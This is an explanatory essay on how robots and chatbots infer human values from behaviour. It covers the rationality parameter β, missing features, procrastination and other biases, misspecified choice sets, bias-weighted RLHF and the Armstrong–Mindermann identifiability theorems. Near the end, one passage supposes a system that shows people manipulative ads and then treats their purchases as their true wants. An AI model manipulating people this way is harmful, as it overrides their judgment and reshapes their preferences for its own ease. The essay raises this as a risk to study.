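Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person, such as carrying an object together, might stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every set of weights. But they write that a robot assisting someone nearby may appropriately "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain" and carry on with its task.

Dismissing the correction is better than learning something false from it, at least in these experiments. But the robot then treats the correction as a mistake, even though a low β was supposed to mean that the robot's model was incomplete. Someone who keeps straightening a tilted cup of hot coffee has a good reason, and the robot would tilt the cup again every time. Whether the robot attributes the push to human error or to a gap in its model makes little difference to that person if it ignores the push either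 way.

β can also stay high when a value is missing, because the missing value can look like slight noise around something the robot does represent. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps their biggest limitation. The problem gets worse with more flexible models. A model with three features fits few demonstrations well by accident, but with hundreds of features or a neural network, some combination will fit almost any single demonstration, and β will be high. They expect that only a lot of varied data can reveal the missing value, because a wrong explanation that fits one situation is unlikely to fit them all.

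### A clumsy person or a missing feature

Even a clearly low β may arise because the person is clumsy, the robot lacks a feature, or people err in ways the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

The pattern of the deviations can help distinguish clumsiness from an unmodeled value. Suppose a clumsy person wants to keep the cup away from the laptop, while a careful person wants to keep it away from their clothes. If the clumsy person's errors go in all directions, they will partly cancel out over many demonstrations and reveal the concern for the laptop, much as 12 imperfect demonstrations revealed the concern for the table. The careful person's deviations all lead away from their body, so more demonstrations won't cancel them out. But β measures only the size of the deviations,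 so somebody also has to examine their direction. A consistent direction still doesn't prove that the person is acting on a value, since someone with a stiff shoulder might also always steer the arm to one side.

Another option is to measure clumsiness separately. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that β should depend on the type of feedback, because guiding a robot is often harder than saying which of two paths is better. Many systems had used the same β for every type, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β separately for each type. They told people what to aim for, collected some feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely.

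In a test of the idea, seven people gave demonstrations and answered comparisons on a simple grid, where slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which type of feedback to request. In simulations, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations when the simulated people were very noisy, even if β was the same for both.

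Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount d, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β · d). With d = 1, the limit is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 10. A system that assumes β = 10 will therefore reject the true reward function after a single mistake, or after a single choice made for a reason the system can't represent. A low β keeps the system from inferring a false reason for the choice, but the system also learns less from it.

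This kind of calibration could help a robot interpret a low β. If someone follows assigned goals accurately but has a much lower β when teaching their own preferences with the same controls and reward scale, clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. Ghosal and colleagues didn't use β this way, and they note that it may be difficult to get people to act on an assigned goal. If people let their own concerns influence the calibration, the fitted β will absorb those too.

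### Handing back control and learning the feature

In later systems, a low β prompts further learning. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that help a person steer a robot arm by inferring the person's goal. Such a robot usually calculates the probability of each goal on a known list. These probabilities must add up to 1, so a wrong goal can get a high probability when the real one isn't on the list. Suppose the list has two goals, and the person's movements have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. The robot will give the first goal a probability of 99.9%, although neither fits. In the paper's test, the probability the robot assigned to a wrong goal quickly rose to 1, while β stayed low for every known goal.

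Their robot therefore decides how much to help based on β. If β is at most 1 for the likeliest goal, the person keeps full control, and the robot's share grows as β rises above 1. If β is low for every goal, the robot also asks for demonstrations of the new task. In a study with 11 people and a simulated arm, this method required less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005) on unfamiliar tasks than a standard method that kept helping with the wrong goal. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with it too. Zurek and colleagues admit that a very noisy operator with a familiar goal might look like someone attempting a new task. That mistake is fairly harmless here because the person only loses the robot's help.

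In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot learn the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold after a correction, the robot asks for feature traces. To teach it about the laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other directions. A neural network learns a feature whose value decreases along every trace, using the Bradley–Terry model to allow for imperfect movements. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the original correction to update the weights, so it no longer ignores that correction.

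In tests with an expert teacher, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a neural network that learned the whole reward function from demonstrations. The researchers also asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator, with 10 traces each. The resulting features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. However, the researchers had told participants which features to teach, whereas someone correcting a robot at home would have to work out what bothered them. The researchers also acknowledge that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so a person can teach every feature separately before the robot learns how to combine them.

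People can also explain in words what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method that revises the list of features in response to a user's spoken or written corrections, estimates the weights on the revised list, and repeats both steps.

Traces and demonstrations help little when two explanations always occur together. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from everything else on the table. They propose that people move the objects instead. The robot then repeats the same motion, so only the moved object can explain why the person made the edit.

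They tested this on a table with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned from traces that moved the arm that the laptop was the reason, and all of them avoided the area around both objects. One model learned roughly the right feature from traces that moved the laptop away. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The 2020 feature-trace method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input didn't include whether a cup was open. Even a method for learning new features can't learn one that depends on something the robot doesn't record. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so it isn't known whether people would find such edits natural.

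### Asking about neglected features

A value can also go missing when the robot has the right feature but the person neglects it while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of somebody who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and pays little attention to the laptop. To represent this, they give each feature i its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ · wᵢ · Φᵢ(path))

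In this version, w stands for reward weights, so there is no minus sign. If βᵢ is 0, every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so we can't tell from them whether the person is indifferent to the feature or didn't attend to it. This is the same scale problem, but for each feature separately.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. It then names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

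In a study with 12 people and a real arm, this improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made the reward worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behavior first made it worse by 0.016. The demonstrations alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers gave every feature the same β, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the robot's explanation. When they used the separate β values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation helped mainly because it gave the researchers good reason to assume what people were attending to.

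The study doesn't show whether the method can tell indifference from inattention, because the researchers told all participants to care about all four features. The method also uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This saves people from pointless questions, but it would also remove features that matter to only a few people. For instance, the researchers treated the distance to an apple on the table as irrelevant, but it might matter to someone with a severe apple allergy.

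*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that weights on irrelevant features are near zero. It then asks the person to compare the pairs of paths it would learn the most from, which usually differ in the neglected features. Before each question, it can also tell the person which feature to focus on. If it does, it sets β to 0 for all the other features, as if they had no influence on the answer.

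In simulations without these explanations, the method did 13% better on average than standard question selection after five questions, and up to 30.8% better. In a study with 12 people who answered 10 questions per task, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, though, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature.

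Setting β to 0 for everything else is a strong assumption. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. If the robot asks about distance from a person, somebody might choose the path that comes closer because it keeps the coffee upright. The model can't attribute that choice to the coffee, so it will treat it either as noise or as evidence that the person cares less about distance. A related problem appeared in the simulations. When only one feature was neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

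Both methods start from a list of candidate features, and the robot can only ask about features on that list. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, the robot had features only for the laptop, the table and efficiency. Distance from the laptop would probably vary a good deal across their corrections, so the robot might well ask about the laptop.

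## A procrastinating writer: models that allow for bias

A system that can represent everything people care about will still infer their values incorrectly if its model of their errors is wrong. The Boltzmann formula treats errors as random, but many follow a pattern, such as putting off unpleasant work. A bias-aware model includes such patterns. Steinhardt and Evans compared the two approaches in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Their example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day.

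### Alice's nine days

Each day Alice either works or relaxes. Working costs her 1 unit of reward and relaxing costs nothing. If she works, she later receives a reward R for the finished paper, minus a tiny cost that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day it is too late to write the paper. The system tries to infer R from her choices. Someone who made no errors would write the paper on the first day if R justified the effort, and otherwise wouldn't write it at all.

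One of the two models assumes Boltzmann choice with an unknown β. After Alice relaxes for six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. If she cared about the paper, working today and working tomorrow would be worth almost the same to her, so the Boltzmann formula would give her at least about an even chance of working each day. Six idle days in a row would then have a probability of at most about 1 in 64, but they would be unsurprising if she didn't care.

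Then Alice writes the paper on the ninth day. A reliable person who cared would have written it earlier, and one who didn't care wouldn't have written it at all, so the model attributes her whole sequence of choices to a high level of noise. Almost random choices carry almost no information about R, so the estimate returns to roughly what it was before the first day.

This model omits a bias rather than a value, but it makes the same two kinds of error. During the first six days it misattributes Alice's procrastination to a low R, and on the ninth day it treats everything she did as noise. An assistant that relied on it might drop the paper from her schedule on day six, and it would learn almost nothing when she finished the paper anyway.

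The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting. People who discount hyperbolically care much less about something a day away than about the same thing now, but hardly distinguish between a wait of 30 days and one of 31. They may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A common formula divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias.

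Suppose that k = 1 and R = 2.5, that the reward arrives the day after Alice works, and that the cost of delay is small enough to ignore. This is how her options look to her on any of the first eight days:

| Option | Cost of the work, as it feels today | Reward, as it feels today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −1 / 2 = −0.5 | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
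| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice decides to work tomorrow. The next day the same figures apply, so she puts the paper off again. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. For any k, she behaves this way when R lies between 1 + k and 1 + 2k. The discounting model can therefore explain all nine choices without noise, as those of someone who values the paper more than the effort. In Steinhardt and Evans's test, this model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. They add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

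### Donuts twice, vegetables once

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that describes a person by what they want, what they believe, how noisily they choose, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own lapses. The model calculates how probable each combination of these is, given what the person did.

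Their examples concern someone walking to lunch in a small neighborhood with a Vegetarian Cafe and two branches of a Donut Store. A walker who doesn't foresee temptation heads for the Cafe but passes a Donut Store on the way and goes in. One who does foresee it takes a longer route to the Cafe that avoids the donuts.

In one test, the walker ate donuts at two lunches and reached the Cafe by the long route at the third. A model without discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the third lunch as noise. The bias-aware model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the Cafe, and this rose when the researchers gave high noise a lower prior probability. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% also thought the walker preferred the Cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. At most, this shows that people find the bias-aware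 interpretation about as natural as the simple one. The researchers call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go straight to the Cafe on two other days, then rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the Donut Store. Without that history, people rated temptation below mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about the closer branch, and ordinary preferences, such as liking the other branch better. The model gave the same ranking, because temptation explains the detour only if the Cafe is better than the donuts but not much better. Similarly, Alice procrastinates only if R falls within a certain range.

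### When a value looks like a bias

A bias-aware model can also make the opposite error and classify one of the person's values as a bias. People also considered a wish for variety as an explanation for the walker's detour, but the model can't represent such a wish. Someone who likes donuts on most days and vegetables now and then could look like someone who prefers vegetables but keeps giving in to temptation.

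The same can happen to Alice. Suppose she has no bias, but her sister is visiting for the first eight days. Working on those days lowers her utility by 2 units instead of 1, because she also loses a day with her sister, so the ninth day is the best time to write. If the system records only whether she worked or relaxed, hyperbolic discounting explains her choices perfectly. The effect of her affection for her sister then appears in k, rather than in β or a false weight. An assistant meant to help her might book writing sessions during the visit.

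To explain why Alice waits, the missing value has to make some days better for working than others. She gives up one of the nine free days no matter when she works, so if she liked them all equally, she would have no reason to wait.

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies this problem in economists' attempts to measure present bias (the tendency to overweight the present) from when people finish tasks. If the cost of a task varies from day to day, even an unbiased person may wait, because tomorrow may be more convenient. In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is unbiased, while the other counts everything after today at 80% of its value. If their daily costs vary in suitably different ways, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point. If they haven't paid by the last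 day, each has a chance of just over 73% of paying then.

In a second example, an unbiased person has five days to complete a task. The analyst knows the average and spread of the daily payoffs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution, which is actually uniform. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the person seems to count the future at about 82% of its value. If the analyst assumes an extreme value distribution, the kind behind the Boltzmann formula, the figure is about 56%. That would be a strong present bias, but it comes entirely from the choice of distribution. The analyst could hardly detect the mistake from the fit, since the log-likelihoods of the true and the wrong model differ by less than 0.005.

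Heidhues and Strack prove that if people become more likely to finish a task as its deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias, including none, some distribution of daily payoffs can explain their behavior. A more general proof shows that behavior alone can't separate biases from preferences. Knowing how much people would pay each day to have someone else do the task would help. In the second example, five days of such answers barely narrow the estimate of present bias, but twenty can determine it quite precisely if the analyst already knows how the person values the long run.

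For some people, more observations of this kind wouldn't settle the matter either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations. We may still doubt it because of what we know about addiction, but that knowledge doesn't come from Bob's choices. To classify his smoking as an error, the system needs an assumption about what counts as a preference or an error. This is called a normative assumption, and observation can't supply it.

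### The objection to an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that correcting for bias always recovers a real preference. Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists implicitly picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody explains how the inner agent forms its preferences, or why they should be complete and consistent.

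One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors doesn't reveal a hidden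 ranking of cake and fruit.

For preference learning, this means that the reward function a system is meant to infer may not exist. A bias-aware model will still return one because its formula includes one. If Alice has never decided how much the paper matters to her compared with her free time, the discounting model can represent that only as uncertainty about R, as if R had a definite value that more data would reveal.

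Infante and colleagues make some exceptions. They accept that when energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, we may reasonably call it a mistake to pay more, because price gives an objective ranking. They also allow that a model with a farsighted and a shortsighted part may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

The best reply doesn't assume that a perfectly rational agent exists inside Alice. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality is enough to make sense of correcting preferences. If Alice sincerely plans every evening to write the next day, regrets it when she doesn't, and would welcome help, then her choices conflict with her own attitudes.

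This reply works well for a procrastinating Alice. It also gives the right answer for the Alice whose sister is visiting, because that Alice has no such plans or regrets. It helps less with the mug, because coherence requires one of the two valuations to change but doesn't determine which. It also relies on evidence about plans and regrets, which a record of work and leisure doesn't contain.

### The cost of the wrong bias

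Despite these difficulties, the Boltzmann model is a risky default. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming Boltzmann choice for people with a different, known bias could be worse than ignoring their behavior and keeping the starting beliefs. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias did better than the Boltzmann model even if it had the wrong strength. Some simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, and others discounted the future too steeply. Modeling either group as if it had the other's bias also worked better than using the Boltzmann model.

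A bias can even make people's preferences easier to infer if the system knows about the bias. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the system learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this revealed their preference.

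The system could benefit in these tests because the researchers had specified which bias to look for. They used simulated people partly because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. Their results therefore show how useful a correct bias model would be, but not how to tell whether somebody has the bias.

Later models estimate people's limits from their behavior. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob et al. (2024) inferred how much computation people put into their decisions. The paper's models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring goals from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting chess moves.

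*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) accounts for consistent deviations without naming a bias. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that is given a reward for short routes still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each deviation as a separate accident. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), and that better policies are more likely. After four days, their model predicts route A. But it takes the reward function as given, so if the person takes route A to walk through a park, the model will predict the route correctly and still count it as suboptimal.

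*More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models forgetfulness. In its simulation, a person has to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching object elsewhere. At every step, each stored memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability, and the system tries to infer that probability. The simulated people all make the best use of the memory they have. Those with perfect memory look once and leave. At a probability of 40% they look several times, and at 70% they sometimes go back to check. Those who forget immediately guess without looking.

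The system inferred this probability from at most 100 steps, with an average error of less than 0.01. An assistant that used the method rarely intervened with people who had good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and gave the most forgetful people directions on where to go.

This is impressive, but Zhu and colleagues told the system the person's reward function, how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took. Even then, the system had trouble telling 40% from 60% for a while. If it also had to infer what people wanted, it might mistake someone who likes to double-check for someone who forgets.

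### Options the person never had

Alice may also have waited because she couldn't start, perhaps because her co-author didn't send the data until the ninth day. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a system wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may infer that the person values not taking it. Here the system has the wrong list of options, which is a different problem from a missing value or a bias.

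*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They measured the damage in simulations. A robot watched a person's route across a grid, inferred how the person felt about lava and travel time, and then planned its own route. The table compares three kinds of error in the robot's list of the person's options. Regret is how much worse the robot's route was than it would have been with the correct list, so a negative number means the error helped.

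| Best route | How the two lists differ | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Each contains routes the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only on the robot's list | The robot's list has everything the person had, and more | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Only on the robot's list | Each contains routes the other lacks | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in each case, so the error often did no harm. The very bad results in the last row come from cases like one in which a person has only two routes, both terrible, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list includes that route but not the other one, and every other route on the list is shorter and has less lava. The robot concludes that the person wants lava and long journeys, when the person wants to avoid both.

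Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But it doesn't protect the shopper, because the robot's mistake there was to assume an option the shopper hadn't noticed.

### Lowering β for biased ratings

Chatbot developers face a similar problem on a larger scale. They usually train a reward model on raters' comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Raters have biases too. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice. Most judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second.

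In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed giving each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (θ − D)))

D is the probability, as judged by another language model, that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets where β begins to fall substantially, and s sets how sharply it falls. D depends on the answer the rater chose, not just on the question, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

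With s = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If three raters prefer answer A, one prefers answer B, and everybody has β = 1, the best fit scores A higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Lowering β equally for everybody makes the difference larger but leaves A ahead. But if the judge assigns D = 0.9 to the three choices of A and D = 0.1 to the choice of B, the best fit scores B higher by about 3.6, even though three of the four raters preferred A.

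Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions that tempt people into particular biases. They generated the comparisons rather than collecting them from real raters, and the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, the chatbot trained with adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without this training and only about 1.7% for versions trained with a fixed β. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the adjusted version still gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time. A test of truthfulness showed no significant loss.

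These gains depend on the judge's accuracy. The judge identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct cases where it tended to get the direction backwards. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four on which the judge did little better than chance, the improvement was at most 1 point.

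Every test question had an answer that the researchers treated as unbiased, so the experiments couldn't show what happens to a value that resembles a bias. One of the biases in the smaller dataset is the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it. Suppose a user asks whether to abandon a struggling project after two years. Three of four raters prefer the answer that recommends finishing it, because they think people should keep their promises to those who joined them. If the judge labels this a sunk cost fallacy and sets D at 0.9, the calculation is the same as above, and the reward model will favor quitting by 3.6. The method has treated the raters' loyalty as noise before the reward model can learn from it.

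Bobu and colleagues treated a low β as a sign that the robot's model was incomplete, whereas here it means that the rater was probably wrong. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good defense in the Linda problem, where one answer is wrong by the laws of probability. It is weaker for sunk costs, because experiments can show that past investments sway people in general, but not that a particular rater had no other reason for a choice. Developers could ask some of the raters whose choices the judge flags to explain them, to find out how often those choices reflect a value rather than a bias.

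## What behavior alone can settle: the identifiability theorems

Designers gave each of the systems described so far a model of how people choose, or at least a short list of errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behavior is enough on its own for a system to work out both what people want and how they err. Later theorems start from a particular rationality model and show how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable.

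### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rationality model in its most general form. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. The person's policy is therefore p(R). They give the system this whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so that a lack of data isn't part of the problem. The system only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

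The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward function is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Someone's behavior in one environment may also fit several goals, but if the person makes no errors, watching them in enough other environments can show which goal they have. When the planner is unknown, more environments don't help, because a wrong planner can match the person's behavior in all of them.

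An assistant can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior. For instance, if the assistant must choose between two meals and has no idea which one the person wants, it can't do better than toss a coin.

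### Moving a value into the planner

Consider again the person who prefers the taste of meal A but never eats an ingredient that their religion forbids. The system in that example had no variable for the rule. Suppose it now records the ingredient and knows exactly what the person does, which is to pick A when the rule allows it and B otherwise. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Reward function | Planner | Best meal if A is allowed | Best meal if A is forbidden |
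|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, with a large penalty for the ingredient | Picks the meal with the highest reward | A | B |
| Taste only | Picks the tastier meal, but shies away from the ingredient | A | A |
| Zero for everything | Indifferent: ignores the reward and follows the policy | Either | Either |
| 1 for the meal the person picks, 0 for the other | Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | A | B |
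| −1 for the meal the person picks, 0 for the other | Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | B | A |

The last three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which exist for any behavior. With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing. With the greedy planner, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never errs, so an assistant can only copy them. With the anti-greedy planner, the person always does what they like least.

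The first two rows matter more for preference learning, because both are things a sensible observer might believe. They are an instance of a general recipe. If a planner p and a reward function X + Y produce some behavior, define a new planner by

q(R) = p(R + Y)

Then q(X) = p(X + Y), so "values X and errs" predicts the same behavior as "values X and Y and does not err". The first explanation treats Y as a bias in the planner instead of a value in the reward function. An assistant that adopts it will buy the forbidden meal to help the person overcome this supposed bias, even though the missing variable was recorded.

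The same method can also work in reverse, treating an outside influence as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases could mean that people are rational and want the products, or that the ads have overridden their judgment. A system that gives even a little credence to the first explanation may have an incentive to push people toward wants that are easy to satisfy.

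### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Most planners that fit someone's behavior are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, known as Kolmogorov complexity. The argument goes as follows:

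1. Any pair that fits the behavior contains a description of that behavior, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. The instruction to apply one to the other is short, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of the behavior into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the reward function looks up what the person does and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner picks the action with the highest number.
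3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing the sign of the true reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few lines. The resulting pair fits equally well and is about as simple as the true one, but its reward function is the exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function, which would make them the simplest explanation by far. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations in the argument add at most a small constant c to a program's length. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, which leaves a gap in the argument. The gap seems harmless, because only someone who already knew the true planner and reward function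 could design a language that favors them.

The proof has a more serious limitation. It shows only that the degenerate pairs' complexity is within c of the simplest pair's, not that they are simpler than the true pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair 20 bits more complex than another would be about a million times less probable. Whether the system would settle on a degenerate pair depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's further conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much longer than a description of their behavior.

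"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that an accurate model of a human planner would be complex because human errors are so detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product and person. Judgments of what counts as an error also vary between cultures, and a description of behavior doesn't determine which judgment to use.

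The choice between a value and an error doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. "Values taste, and shies away from the ingredient" and "values taste and the rule" are about equally long, because both have to mention the ingredient once. In general, both q and X + Y contain Y, so simplicity gives the system no strong reason to put Y in one place rather than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs pose essentially the same problem if the complexity measure counts a program's running time, or if only the planner's or only the reward function's complexity is limited.

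### How far shared assumptions fill the gap

The theorem applies to a system that assumes nothing about the planner. A system that assumes Boltzmann choice can still learn a great deal about preferences if the assumption is true, but the theorem shows that its conclusions come partly from that assumption, and that more data of the same kind can't test that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful about finding suitable assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The theorem also applies to people, so they must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn by observing behavior. If researchers could write down a small set of these, a system might infer the rest from data.

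This is a good answer to the degenerate pairs, since hardly anybody would accept that a shopper wants nothing or hates everything in the basket. It probably also settles the case of the forbidden ingredient, since most people recognize a religious rule as something a person cares about. But shared assumptions are weakest where a system would need them most. For example, Horter and colleagues' method might treat a rater's loyalty to a struggling project as a sunk cost fallacy, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is one.

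Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence for the conjecture supports this worry. They cite a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's reports of their own values also change with the order of the questions. If an assumption depends on who is judging and when, a system has to rely on somebody's judgment. Relying on the majority's would count unusual values as errors. Similarly, a language model that drops features a typical person wouldn't care about may ignore somebody's allergy.

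Another approach is to learn the planner separately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) contrasts Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where a system learns the planner and the reward function together from one stream of data, with work by Rohin Shah and colleagues that learned them in two steps. If people first act on goals the system already knows, their mistakes show how they plan. Shah and colleagues ran into considerable practical difficulties. Even if the method worked well, it would assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Their behavior can't confirm this without a known reward function to compare it with.

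Asking people what they want helps in practice, but the theorem still applies because an answer is also an action. A planner can produce false answers as easily as bad purchases. A system that learns from what people say relies on the normative assumption that they mostly mean it. This is much weaker than assuming that they choose well, and most people would accept it.

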